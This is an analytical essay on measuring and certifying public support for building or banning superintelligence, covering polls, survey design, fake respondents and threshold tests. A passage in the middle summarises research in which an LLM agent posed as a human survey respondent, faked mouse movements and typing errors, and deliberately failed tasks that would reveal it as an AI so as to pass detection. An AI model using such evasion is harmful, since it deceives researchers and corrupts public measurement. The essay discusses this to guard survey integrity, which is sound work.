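People may also want a product for themselves but oppose it for society, even without peer pressure. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people as consumers pursue what they want for themselves, while as citizens they judge what their community should do. He described asking his students about a ski resort Disney had planned for a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed visiting it, but they overwhelmingly opposed building it.

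Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, as TechSpot reports, 31 percent expected AI to affect their own lives negatively and 23 percent positively. For society, 40 percent expected a negative effect and 16 percent a positive one. Since about half of adults use chatbots, at least a third of adults must use them without expecting AI to be good for society.

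An economist could fairly warn that polls can mislead, because one person's vote or survey answer almost never decides anything. Citizens can therefore hold noble views without bearing the consequences, while consumers have to live with their bad choices. But the students in the social media experiment offered money for a campus without TikTok, and their choices as individual users still gave the wrong idea of what they wanted collectively.

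The letter's condition concerns citizens' judgment about whether society should allow superintelligence. A person could answer yes or no whether they use AI every day or never.

### What adoption does show

Widespread use is good evidence that people find AI useful, and it might lead to support for superintelligence later. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 42 percent of people who had bought in to superhuman AI used AI tools daily. Among those who had not bought in, 27 percent had never used AI tools.

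The 42 percent is the share of bought-in adults who used AI daily, not the share of daily users who had bought in. Since 16 percent of adults had bought in, about 7 percent of all adults had bought in and used AI daily. This group could have been a majority of daily users only if fewer than about 13 percent of adults used AI daily. If a quarter did, as in the 2026 surveys, about 27 percent of daily users had bought in.

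Even among daily users, only 39 percent supported unrestricted development. The three approaches they supported most were regulating AI like software, regulating it like pharmaceuticals, and developing it slowly under heavy regulation.

So far, more use has not brought more support. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent in the Rutgers surveys, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent. The share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else, at 48 percent compared with 50 percent. These were not probability samples, but other surveys point the same way:

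- Gabriel Weinberg, writing as yegg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup figures for Generation Z. Use barely changed between 2025 and 2026, from 79 to 81 percent, while anger rose from 22 to 31 percent.
- *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves on using AI in decisions such as hiring and prisoner release. The share of answers calling it "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent as generative AI spread.
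- Gallup found that Americans' attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

These trends don't rule out that using AI makes people more supportive of superintelligence, since attitudes might have become even more negative if fewer people had found AI helpful. To test this, researchers could give a random half of a sample free access to a good AI service for a year, then ask both halves whether anyone should build superintelligence. If the half with access were more supportive, developers would have evidence that using their products can increase support, but they would still have to ask the public whether to build superintelligence.

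## Who would measure support and certify it

So far, most of those polling the public about superintelligence have had a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its poll on 19 October, two weeks after the interviews ended and at most three days before its letter became public. The institute chose the question, the timing and whether to publish, though nothing suggests that it misreported the results. A developer running its own poll could make the same choices.

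A sponsor who can choose which polls to publish can make support look stronger than it is, even if every question is fair. Suppose true support is 56 percent and the threshold is 60 percent. Chance, wording and the week's news make results vary from poll to poll, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single poll then has a 16 percent chance of reaching the threshold, but a sponsor who runs five independent polls and publishes only the best has a 58 percent chance.

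### Surveys that already exist

A standing survey repeats its questions on a schedule, so a sponsor has less room to choose the questions or their timing. The Eurobarometer covers the most countries among standing surveys that use random samples. According to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), the Commission's communication department requests and co-ordinates the standard edition, and interviewers spoke to about 26,400 EU citizens face to face for the spring 2026 edition.

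The European Commission also runs an annual survey on digital policy. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that interviews for the 2026 edition took place in February and March. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80 percent of Europeans want AI carefully regulated for safety even if this constrains developers, while 15 percent want as few restrictions as possible. This question, like others about regulation, doesn't measure buy-in.

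In the US, the research organisation NORC has run the General Social Survey since 1972, mostly with money from the National Science Foundation. The survey now runs about every two years, which is slow for this subject. Pew Research Center surveys its American Trends Panel many times a year. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a questionnaire from February, includes questions on whether AI is advancing too quickly and whether the government can regulate it effectively. None of the released questions is about superintelligence, though Pew has held some back.

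The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published results from two surveys. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (DSIT, 2024) reports the fourth round of a tracker that began in 2021. In each round, the research company Savanta interviewed more than 4,000 people online and a much smaller group with little digital experience by phone. In July 2026, DSIT released the first results of a larger annual survey, with 30,698 responses from randomly chosen addresses (DSIT, 2026).

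Only the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, has asked about superintelligence by name in its regular survey, called AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 the median guess, excluding people who said never, was that superintelligence would arrive in five years. That year, 63 percent of respondents supported banning general AI smarter than humans. The institute didn't define these terms, so respondents had to interpret them themselves.

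| Survey | Sampling | Frequency | Funding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer | Random samples in every EU country | Standard edition twice a year, digital edition yearly | EU institutions | No regular question |
| General Social Survey | Random US addresses | About every two years | Mainly the National Science Foundation | No regular question |
| American Trends Panel | Panel recruited from random US addresses | Many surveys a year | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts | None in the 2026 questions released so far |
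| UK tracker | Online sample matched to the population, plus phone interviews | Four rounds, 2021–2024 | UK government | No regular question |
| New UK survey | Random UK addresses | Yearly | UK government | None among the published AI findings |
| AIMS | Online panels matched to the US census | 2021, 2023 (twice) and 2024 | Sentience Institute | Yes, on timing and bans |

The survey with the most relevant questions therefore has one of the weaker samples. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) show that results can depend on where respondents are recruited. In late 2024 they gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 people from panels run by Ipsos and other companies, and to 1,510 people from the online platform Prolific. After weighting, answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 66 percent in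 the panel sample and 57 percent in the Prolific sample. Organisers could avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a few fixed questions on superintelligence to the surveys that already use random samples.

### What the 2018 survey registered

Researchers pre-registered AI surveys before ChatGPT existed. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, registered their analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, named their funders, and published the questionnaire.

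One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Developing it was supported by 31 percent and opposed by 27 percent, so about 42 percent took neither side. Supporters were therefore 53 percent of the people who took a side but only 31 percent of everyone. The researchers weren't testing buy-in and had no pass mark to register. But their result shows why registering the analysis isn't enough, because a campaign could still decide afterwards whether to count the people who took neither side.

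The Sentience Institute recorded its researchers' predictions before the first AIMS survey, registered the 2024 round in advance, and published the data and code. The AI Policy Institute published full results and question wordings for its June 2026 poll. These help readers check the numbers, but readers can't tell from them what result the organisers would have counted as success. Nobody appears to have registered in advance how much public support for superintelligence would be enough.

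### A protocol

A credible test would need these steps, in this order:

1. Fix the definition and the set of wordings, including translations.
2. Publish the decision rule. It has to give the threshold, the denominator, the weights and the treatment of "not sure". The organisers should also publish their analysis code and run it on invented data, so that they have nothing left to decide once the answers arrive.
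3. Draw probability samples through at least two independent organisations.
4. Carry out the interviews on dates set in advance.
5. Release the anonymised raw data, so that outsiders can recalculate the result.
6. Have a named body declare a pass, a fail or no valid result by a deadline.

Independence in the third step needs checking, because different sponsors can hire the same company, whose mistakes may then affect all their surveys. For example, Verian conducted the European Parliament's *EU-wide survey* in spring 2026 and, according to DSIT's paper questionnaire, also runs the new UK survey.

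The rule must also cover disagreement between the organisations. If each interviews 2,000 people, true support is 60 percent, and weighting increases the variance by half, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3.7 points only about one time in 20. The organisers could average the two results if the gap is smaller, and declare no valid result if it is larger.

### News, campaigns and people who don't answer

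Fixed dates prevent a sponsor from waiting for good news, but developers would know the dates too, and one could announce a medical breakthrough the week before. Spreading the interviews out would reduce the effect. DSIT started its fieldwork in three batches, in November, January and February, and a similar design would let analysts check whether opinion jumped between batches. It wouldn't help if the good news continued throughout the fieldwork.

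Campaigners could also tailor their advertising to the wording of the survey question. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more a social indicator affects decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. If everyone knew the exact wording, a company could spend a year advertising a phrase from it, such as "under strict safeguards". To make this harder, the organisers could publish a dozen approved wordings and draw four by lottery just before the interviews. Campaigners would then have to persuade people about superintelligence in general, which they have every right to do, though a rich campaign could still outspend a poor one.

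Asking a panel the same questions about superintelligence every few months can also distort the results. Members may stop reading the questions carefully, drop out, or study the subject and no longer resemble the public. Organisers can check for this by comparing long-standing members with new recruits, or avoid it by drawing a fresh sample each time. Fresh samples cost more, though, and can't show which individuals changed their minds.

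Low response rates are harder to deal with. Only 25 percent of households and an estimated 21 percent of adults took part in the new UK survey, despite up to three reminder letters and paper questionnaires for poorer areas and older households. Pew's panel surveys typically have a cumulative response rate of about 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. A low rate biases the result only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. For example, if 21 percent respond and 60 percent of them support superintelligence, but only 55 percent of everyone else does, true support is 56 percent.

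Weighting may not fix this. In the AIMS comparison, demographics and experience with AI explained only 4 percent of the gap between the two samples in moral concern for AI, and adjusting for them widened the gap on several other measures. A better check is to send interviewers to the homes of a few hundred people who didn't respond and see whether their answers differ, although some will refuse again.

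### Respondents who are not people

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to test whether AI could pass as a human respondent. One part extracts each question from the web page, along with any images or video. The other sends the question to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and the answers given so far. The program then enters the model's answer, simulating human mouse movements, reading times and typing errors. A prompt of about 500 words describes how to behave but not how to answer any particular question.

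The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks. The instructions on one item were for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It declined 98 percent of the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution.

A short instruction to favour one party changed the fake respondent's political answers, while its stated party stayed much the same. Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead.

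A buy-in test could be just as easy to tip. If support among n real respondents is p, and the threshold t is higher, a campaign needs

n(t − p)/(1 − t)

fake yes answers to reach it. With 1,000 real respondents, 58 percent support and a threshold of 60 percent, that is 50. Opponents could do the same in reverse. If real support were 62 percent, 34 fake noes would make the proposal fail.

Researchers disagree about how common fake respondents already are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. The five best tests flagged 2.4 percent of those people and every commercial agent working from simple instructions. On seven online platforms, the share of responses that failed ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical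 Turk. Each platform's sample had only 76 to 205 respondents, and some failures may have come from humans who looked up or pasted answers.

A study that Prolific funded found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify these figures because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. Their group includes a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, and a journal rejected their paper.

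Others think people are a bigger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher describes networks of people who trade Mechanical Turk accounts and share tips on getting into paid surveys.

These estimates mostly concern people who want to earn money, which would not be a campaign's motive. Zhang and colleagues gave one designer full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never caught the resulting agent. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so they reasonably concluded that nobody could use it to make a profit. But a campaign could produce the 50 fake answers in the example for about $310 at that price. Getting 50 accounts past a platform's identity checks would probably be harder than covering that cost.

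Organisers should publish the wordings and the decision rule in advance, but that experiment shows why they have to keep the detection tests secret until the interviews are over. An independent auditor could hold a sealed copy of the tests, so that nobody can change them after seeing whose answers they remove.

The best protection is to invite people at randomly chosen addresses, because an attacker can't volunteer to take part. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune. They are much safer, but each letter for the new UK survey contained login details for up to four adults, and one person could use them all.

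Genuine respondents can also ask a chatbot for help. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Chatbot help would undermine any check that relies on people explaining superintelligence in their own words. Face-to-face interviews, like those for the standard Eurobarometer, largely solve the problem but cost far more.

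### Who would declare the result

The certifier needs enough independence to announce an unwelcome result, and enough reach to cover everyone whose support counts.

| Body | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics agency | Strong if separate from ministries, but governments can dismiss its head | One country |
| Electoral commission | Varies by country, often with legal protection | One country |
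| Court | Usually the strongest | One country, and only when someone brings a case |
| International body | Free of any single government, but dependent on its members | Many countries, if they accept its decision |

A statistics agency has the skills to measure public support. The new UK survey follows the official Code of Practice for Statistics, and a named statistician is responsible for it. But the department that runs it also promotes AI. In the foreword to the 2024 tracker, the minister for AI wrote that data and AI hold "unparalleled potential". An agency outside the ministry would be more credible, but it could still face political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

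Electoral commissions know less about sampling but more about disputed results. Britain's Electoral Commission tested the question for the 2016 referendum on EU membership and recommended replacing the yes-or-no answer with "remain" and "leave", and the government accepted the recommendation. The US has no close equivalent, since the states run elections and the Federal Election Commission regulates campaign money.

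Courts would be better at deciding whether the organisers followed the published rule than at certifying public support. Judges in Canada and Northern Ireland declined to say how much support is enough.

An international body would be the natural choice if the whole world had to agree. The United Nations certified the result of Ivory Coast's 2010 presidential election, recognising the challenger, Alassane Ouattara, as the winner. But the country's Constitutional Council declared the sitting president re-elected, and around 3,000 people died in the conflict that followed. The UN's certification was independent, but it could not make the loser leave office. Governments that wanted superintelligence could ignore a failed test in the same way.

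Splitting the work among several institutions seems better than relying on one body. In each country, a statistics agency could commission the surveys, an electoral commission could declare the result, and the courts could hear complaints. An international office could check that every country had used the same rule. A government would then have to control several institutions to fake a passing result, although some governments already control all of theirs.

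### Whether a survey can authorise anything

Some people will object that even a well-run survey cannot authorise superintelligence. Survey respondents are accountable to no one, unlike legislators, who answer to voters. People outside the sample also have no say, whereas a referendum gives every citizen a chance to take part.

This is a good reason not to let a survey end the ban by itself, but a survey could still have a more limited legal role. A pass could oblige the government to hold a vote, as likely support for Irish unity does in Northern Ireland. Or the law could bar the legislature from lifting the ban without a pass, but leave it free to keep the ban after one. The 2025 letter fits this second role.

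The survey's threshold should depend on its role. If the survey triggers a vote by mistake, the country holds an unnecessary vote, so a simple majority in the survey could be enough. If passing the survey is a necessary condition for building, it is one of the last protections before developers start, which justifies a higher threshold.

Requiring both a survey pass and legislative approval would also protect less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because legislators read polls, and a false pass would make them more likely to approve. Suppose the survey wrongly passes a plan one time in 20, and legislators would wrongly approve it one time in five. Both errors would happen together one time in 100 if they were independent, but the survey's influence on legislators would make that more frequent.

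A critic could reply that a necessary condition still gives a few thousand strangers a veto over elected representatives. But the representatives would have created that veto themselves by passing a law that required the survey. They could repeal the law if they thought the survey had failed, though they would have to do so openly and explain to voters why they no longer wanted to wait for the public's agreement.

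## Three complete tests applied to current figures

A legislature that required a survey before lifting the ban would have to write every part of the test into one rule. The three tests below are illustrations that no government or campaign has proposed. A plan passes a test only if it meets every line in that test's column.

| Part | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One wording | Three fixed wordings, each of which must pass | One wording, put to people after a balanced briefing and discussion |
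| Electorate | One country | Each developer country | Each developer country, and the world's population |
| Threshold | More than 50% | At least 60% | At least two thirds |
| Strong opposition | No limit | No limit | At most 25% |
| Duration | One survey | Every six months for three years | Every year for five years |
| Pollsters | One | Two, each of which must find a pass | One for each population |

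All three use probability samples and keep people who aren't sure in the denominator. The developer countries are the US and China.

The middle test's threshold is 60 percent, but in practice passing it requires about 64 percent support, which is not far below the strict test's two thirds. Three years of half-yearly surveys makes seven rounds, counting the first and last. With three wordings and two pollsters, that is 42 results in each country. If each result comes from an independent random sample of 1,000 people, a country with constant true support of 62 percent has less than a 2 percent chance of passing all 42. At 64 percent support, the chance is roughly 85 percent.

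### Support for building

US support currently fails even the lenient test. In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette found that 16 percent of adults had bought in to superhuman AI. Mousicos reported that a year later 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, so at most 42 percent could have been in favour.

| Line | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 16% in 2025, at most 42% in 2026 | Fails |
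| At least 60% in three wordings | The same two polls | Fails |
| Two pollsters | Bryson Gillette ran both polls | Not measured |
| Three or five years | Two different questions, a year apart | Not measured |
| Two thirds of informed opinion | 13% of high scorers on an AI quiz | Not measured, but far below |
| Strong opposition of at most 25% | 30% said "never" | Not measured |
| China and the world | Neither poll went beyond the US | Not measured |

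Neither poll was clearly a probability sample, so someone could object that even the lenient test has no valid result. A majority could have supported building only if the 2026 poll understated support by more than 8 points and everyone who didn't oppose building supported it. Samples can be that far off. Pauketat and colleagues found a 9-point difference between two sets of respondents on banning sentient AI. But it is much less likely that the sample was that far off and that nobody was undecided.

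Whether strong opposition falls under the cap is the hardest part to guess. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI was "extremely" bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That would be well under the cap, while the 30 percent who said "never" would exceed it. But the poll asked about AI in general, and the 2025 survey on superhuman AI didn't measure how strongly people felt.

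A proposal that has already failed one line of a test would still fail, whatever the missing measurements showed. Those measurements would matter once US support rose, because passing the middle or strict test requires evidence on every line, including a survey in China that could be hard to conduct or to trust.

### If safety were proven

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had wanted proof of safety then said yes, US support would be 50 percent, or 66 percent if the whole ambiguous group also said yes. Within that range, whether support counts as strong buy-in starts to depend on the test.

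With support at exactly 50 percent, the proposal still fails the lenient test, but it would pass with about one more point from the ambiguous group. It would need 10 of that group's 16 points to reach 60 percent, and 14 to reach the 64 percent that the middle test requires in practice. Even all 16 would leave support just short of two thirds, so to pass the strict test the proposal would also need support from a few people who now say "never" or who gave no usable answer.

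The strict test's 25 percent cap on strong opposition could be a second obstacle. If all 30 percent who said "never" kept that view, at least one in six of them would have to hold it only mildly for the cap to be met.

These figures overstate support, because some conditional supporters would doubt the proof or have other objections. If four in five conditional supporters said yes, support would range from 43 to 59 percent. Passing the lenient test would then require almost half of the ambiguous group, and passing the middle test would require some people who had said "never" to change their minds. So a small change in how many people stick to their earlier answer matters as much as whether the threshold is 50 or 60 percent.

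### Support for a ban

The opposite claim is that the public strongly backs prohibition. It does much better, but the result depends on the kind of prohibition.

In a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48 percent favoured a pause, 31 percent favoured continuing and 22 percent didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

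| What people favoured | Source | In favour | Highest threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 82% | Two thirds |
| A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams, 2026 | 68% | Two thirds |
| Superhuman AI only once safe, or never | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 64% | 60% |
| Regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | Vox, 2023 | 63% | 60% |
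| A ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 63% | 60% |
| A pause in AI development | The Blaze, 2026 | 48% | None |
| Superhuman AI never | Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 30% | None |
| A ban on more powerful AI, rather than safety standards | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 21% | None |

A prohibition that ends once safety is proven would probably pass the lenient test, but a permanent one would fail if the 2025 answers are a fair guide. The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill doesn't necessarily contradict this, because that question combined the ban with a temporary pause.

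"Probably" is necessary because the polls with the best samples, such as AP-NORC's, covered the pace of AI instead of a ban. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result from a February survey, in which 63 percent chose "too quickly" and 16 percent were not sure. The AI Policy Institute asked about bans directly, but its 2026 respondents came from opt-in panels.

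On the middle test, the US result depends on which three wordings the organisers fix. The first three in the table all exceed 60 percent and come from three different pollsters. Replacing any of them with the Politico question would produce a fail. (A real test would also need both pollsters to ask all three questions.)

The duration line has no valid result either, because the 63 percent figures from 2023 and 2026 come from different questions. The 2023 question was about preventing superintelligence through regulation, while the 2026 question offered a temporary ban or no regulation at all. Support could have changed between the two years even though the figures match.

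On the strict test, opponents of building superintelligence can point to the 2025 quiz, where 72 percent of high scorers had not bought in, which is above two thirds. But these people were quizzed rather than briefed, and "not bought in" includes people who would accept a safe system. Strong opposition to the Sanders and Casar bill must have been within the cap, since Common Dreams reports that only 25 percent opposed it at all. Prohibition still hasn't passed the strict test, because no poll in the table covers China or the world.

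### What the default decides

A country that followed the lenient test today would prohibit superintelligence whatever its default policy, because a conditional ban has majority support and building superintelligence does not.

The stricter the test, the harder it is to change existing policy. Neither a ban nor building superintelligence has passed the middle or strict test, so current policy would stay in place under either one. In the US, that policy allows development, because Congress hasn't passed a ban. If legislators required any change to pass the strict test, developers could keep working towards superintelligence with buy-in from 16 percent of the public. If a ban were already in force, the same requirement would preserve it even if support for building later rose to 66 percent.

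Campaigners on both sides therefore have a reason to demand a strict test of their opponents and a lenient one of themselves. The 2025 letter's supporters would want an easier test for the ban than for lifting it, and irreversibility is a good argument for that. But that argument is about risk, so polls can't supply it, and it would hold even if most people disagreed with it.

Both claims can also succeed at different times. Someone who wants superintelligence "only once it is safe" supports a ban until it is proven safe and may support building it afterwards. Organisers can therefore infer little from a large majority for the ban today about whether the public would agree to lift it.

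### Changing one part at a time

To see which choice matters most, it helps to compare figures that differ in one respect and share everything else as far as possible.

| Part changed | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to a ban | No regulation (63%) or safety standards (21%) | 42 points |
| End condition | "Only once safe" or "never" (64%), or "never" alone (30%) | 34 points |
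| Threshold | Half or two thirds | 17 points |
| Electorate | Politico's voters on the left (58%) or right (44%) | 14 points |
| Denominator | Politico's pause without "don't know" (61%) or with it (48%) | 13 points |
| Date | Opposition to local data centres in early 2026 (49%) or four months later (61%) | 12 points |
| Source of the sample | Two samples asked about banning sentient AI (66% and 57%) | 9 points |
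| Knowledge | High scorers not bought in (72%) or all adults (64%) | 8 points |

The choice of question affects the verdict most. Support for a ban exceeds 60 percent when the alternative is no regulation, but falls far below half when the alternative is safety standards. For building superintelligence today, the verdict is the same at every threshold from a simple majority upwards. It does matter which answers count as a yes, because including people who want proof of safety raises support from 16 to 50 percent.

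Raising the threshold from half to two thirds reverses the verdict on only three of the eight results about bans, the ones at 63 and 64 percent. Excluding people who didn't know from Politico's poll also reverses one verdict, by raising the result from below half to 61 percent. For organisers, choosing between 60 percent and two thirds matters less than settling the question and the denominator.

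The ranking covers only what pollsters have measured. The choice of countries could matter as much as the question asked, since trust in one's own country to regulate AI varied by 67 points between countries in Pew's 2025 survey. Nobody can work out from that gap how much the choice of countries would affect measured support for superintelligence.

The required duration also sets the earliest possible date for a pass. If the first surveys took place in January 2027, nobody could pass the middle test before January 2030 or the strict test before January 2032, even with 90 percent support throughout. Developers who expected to be ready sooner would see the waiting period as the most important part of the test, and so would opponents, who would gain those years whatever the public thought.

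### Whether any technology could pass the strict test

The history of IVF in Australia is evidence against the objection that the strict test amounts to a permanent ban because the public never agrees so strongly about anything new. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77 percent in 1981. It fell 8 points within a year to about 69 percent, still above two thirds, and had reached 86 percent by 2001. Strong opposition could not have exceeded 14 percent then.

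Other technologies would have failed the strict threshold. In the US, 60 percent favoured IVF just after the first birth in 1978, which meets only the middle threshold. American support for nuclear power was 62 percent in 2010, short of two thirds, and had fallen to 44 percent by 2016. European support for genetically modified food never came close. The strict threshold therefore separates technologies that became widely accepted from those that stayed controversial, as a test of strong support should.

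But the Australian surveys support only part of the strict test. They covered one country, didn't brief respondents, and began after the first IVF babies had been born. The strict test requires two-thirds support before superintelligence exists, and the IVF surveys can't show that a technology could win that much support in advance. The nearest example is the vote in Ignace, where 77 percent of the 640 voters accepted a nuclear waste repository before it was built, but they lived in one small township that stood to receive a large payment.

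The worldwide line has no precedent in these histories, so the critic's charge is strongest against it. It would be reasonable to ask the test's designers to defend that line separately, by arguing that everyone would share the risk, rather than treat it as one more sign of strong support. The two-thirds threshold needs less defence, because Australian support reached it for a technology that had alarmed many people only a few years earlier.
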